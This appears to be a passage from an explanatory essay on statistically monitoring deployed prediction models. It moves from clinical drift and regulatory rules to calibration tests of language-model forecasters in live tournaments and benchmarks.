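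A hospital that finds a fault in a model cannot always fix it. Davis and colleagues note that licences for commercial models may forbid local recalibration, so the hospital must either tolerate the error or switch the model off. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) lists a case from the pandemic in which sepsis alerts rose by 43 percent and the hospital temporarily deactivated the model. Small hospitals also have monthly figures that are too noisy to distinguish drift from chance. Davis and colleagues suggest that these hospitals could pool their data with others.

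### What the usual monitoring methods guarantee

Few reports from 2010 to 2025 on prediction models in clinical use described any continuing monitoring, according to a review by Amusa and colleagues. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes monitoring that ranges from occasional inspection by engineers to fully automatic alerts. True outcomes are often unavailable while a system runs, so operators commonly watch for changes in the inputs or the predictions instead. This can warn them early, but it does not test calibration.

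The simplest policy is to update on a schedule. The owners of QRISK, which predicts heart attacks and strokes, update it every year, and the surgical risk models of the American College of Surgeons are updated twice a year. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, went 12 years without an update. Updating on a schedule involves no alarms, so it cannot cause false ones, but a failure that begins just after one update can last until the next.

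Scheduled revalidation adds a test at each date, so false alarms accumulate over the years as they do with any repeated test.

Rolling windows make it harder to see how the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated checks. Suppose a hospital runs a 5 percent test on Levy and colleagues' schedule. With 25,677 patients, it would make 48 checks, and each window would share three quarters of its patients with the previous one. Twelve of the windows have no patients in common, so the chance of at least one false alarm is at least 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. The true figure lies between that and the 91 percent that 48 independent checks would give.

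A fixed threshold on the size of the error has no set false-alarm probability, because the probability depends on the number of cases. Suppose a hospital investigates whenever observed readmissions differ from expected ones by more than 10 percent. Chance alone will cause an investigation in roughly three months out of ten if the hospital expects 100 readmissions a month, but almost never if it expects 1,600. The operator can use such a threshold to decide which errors matter, but still needs a test to decide whether an error is real.

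None of these methods is anytime-valid, so the hospital results above are not evidence for or against e-value tests in live operation.

We also cannot tell from the hospital results which check would have caught a failure first. Kopanitsa calculated the monthly slopes after all the outcomes had arrived, and nobody knows on which day each system began to fail. To compare detection delays in practice, a hospital would have to run several monitors at once on the same stream, fix their thresholds in advance at comparable false-alarm rates and record every alarm. Even then, if staff acted on the first alarm, the failure might end before the slower monitors could detect it.

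### What official bodies ask for

Regulators usually require monitoring without saying how to test. The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires manufacturers to keep collecting data on how their devices perform after sale. They must report statistically significant increases in certain incidents, but they choose the statistical method and the observation period. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices lets manufacturers seek advance approval for planned updates, with a protocol for testing each one, but does not prescribe a calibration test.

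US bank regulators took a similar approach in their 2011 guidance on model risk. They asked banks to monitor models continually and compare forecasts with actual outcomes, but let each bank choose the technique. A bank could satisfy that request with a yearly backtest, a dashboard of AUC values, or separate level and slope tests like those in the mortgage replay.

For trading losses, however, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, specified a test in 1996. Each day, the bank uses its model to forecast a loss that it should exceed on only 1 percent of days. The supervisor counts how often losses exceeded the forecast in the last 250 trading days. Up to four times is acceptable, five to nine can raise the capital the bank must hold, and ten or more leads the supervisor to presume that the model is faulty.

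If the model is right and the days are independent, the chance of five or more such losses in 250 days is about 11 percent, and the chance of ten or more is about 0.03 percent. Over ten separate years, a perfect model therefore has a 68 percent chance of landing in the middle zone at least once, but only a 0.3 percent chance of reaching the top one. The rule allows many mild false alarms and very few serious ones, which is a sensible compromise. However, it counts only how often losses exceed the forecast and does not measure whether those days come in clusters.

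In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), a survey of open problems in monitoring AI systems more broadly. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants in all. It lists the lack of trusted standards, the difficulty of detecting drift, missing or delayed labels, and the choice of baselines and thresholds as unsolved problems. The survey is mainly about generative AI, and it sets no requirements and recommends no statistical test.

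Participants disagreed about how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another asked how statistics have to change when a system moves from development to production. Anytime-valid tests are part of the answer, but the people using them still have to obtain the missing labels and decide how large an error is worth acting on.

### Language models and questions they may have seen

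Language models can also be forecasters, for example by assigning a probability to a party winning an election. Checking them on a fixed set of old questions is quick because the answers are already known, but those answers may also be in the model's training data. If the training data included the election result, the model can give the winner 99 percent without forecasting anything, and its accuracy and measured calibration will both look excellent.

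*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses 3,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, drawn from more than 600,000 closed markets. Each model gets only the question, without search results or market prices. This makes the models simple to compare, but if a question closed before a model's training data ended, the model may have seen the outcome in training. Giving a model a search engine can also reveal the outcome, since it may find an article written after the event.

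Live questions avoid this because their answers are not yet known. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four AI systems to search the web and forecast each of the 104 matches about 24 hours before kickoff. Each system gave probabilities for a win by either side and for a draw. The ECE in the table uses ten bins to compare the probability each system gave its most likely result with how often that result occurred. The Brier score adds the squared errors over all three results, so lower is better.

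| Forecaster | Favourite correct | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.471 | 0.116 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.473 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.483 | 0.068 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3% | 0.471 | 0.097 |
| Betting market | 68.3% | 0.469 | not given |

All four systems were underconfident: their favourites won more often than the systems had predicted. Ding and colleagues conclude that the systems can be told apart by calibration but not by accuracy. However, 104 matches are too few to support that conclusion. If the stated probabilities fall into about six of the ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an estimated ECE of about 0.09 by chance, and the four measured values lie on both sides of 0.09.

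The underconfidence is also uncertain. If Claude's errors all go in the same direction, its favourites had an average stated probability of about 55 percent and won 66 percent of the time, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. A gambler who knew both figures in advance and treated every favourite as a 55 percent forecast would have ended the tournament with a wealth of about 18, just short of the 20 needed to reject calibration. For Gemini, the difference is at most 1.4 standard errors.

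The four systems also do not provide four independent pieces of evidence. They chose the same favourite in 92 percent of matches, and their probabilities for the first-listed team had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's. The market looked underconfident too, since teams it gave around a 62 percent chance won 78 percent of the time. The simplest explanation is that favourites won unusually often in this tournament, which made every forecaster that followed the market look too cautious.

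### Live tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs larger live comparisons in its FutureEval tournaments. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 1.25 points in the spring of 2026 and by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025.

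These scores measure relative accuracy, which combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. But for yes/no questions they have a direct connection to betting. If an event happens, the bots' score is

100 · ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

and if it does not, the same formula applies to the probabilities of the event not happening. Apart from the factor of 100, this is the change in log wealth of a gambler who bets on the bots' forecasts against the professionals'. With the sign reversed, it is a bet on the professionals against the bots.

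Converting the scores into a gambler's wealth shows how much the gap has narrowed. At a lead of 20.03 points per question, a gambler who backed the professionals would reach a wealth of 20 after about 15 yes/no questions. At 0.26 points, she would need more than 1,100 questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring tournament, in which the professionals led by 2.51 points per question on 63 yes/no questions. Her wealth there would be about 4.9, which is not enough to reject the bots' probabilities.

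This is only an illustration, because many of the questions were open at the same time, so the gambler could not have settled each bet before placing the next. If she had reached 20 with properly ordered bets, she would have shown that the bots' probabilities were wrong given what the professionals knew. Those probabilities could still have matched the observed frequencies overall, as they do for the forecaster who always quotes the long-run chance of rain.

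ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, also tests forecasts of unresolved questions. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. For the leading system, from Cassi AI, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.41, though equally accurate forecasters can still differ in calibration. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the different questions.

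Changing predictors also complicate live testing. Metaculus lets bot makers update their bots during a tournament, so a season's score may describe several versions of a bot. Such a score is a fair measure of the service a user would have received, but it provides little evidence about the latest version. Metaculus also runs its own bots and leaves them unchanged for the whole season, which gives a cleaner record of a particular model. On ForecastBench, a new system must wait 50 days to appear on the main leaderboard. Its developer can release a successor in that time, and the successor starts without a live record.
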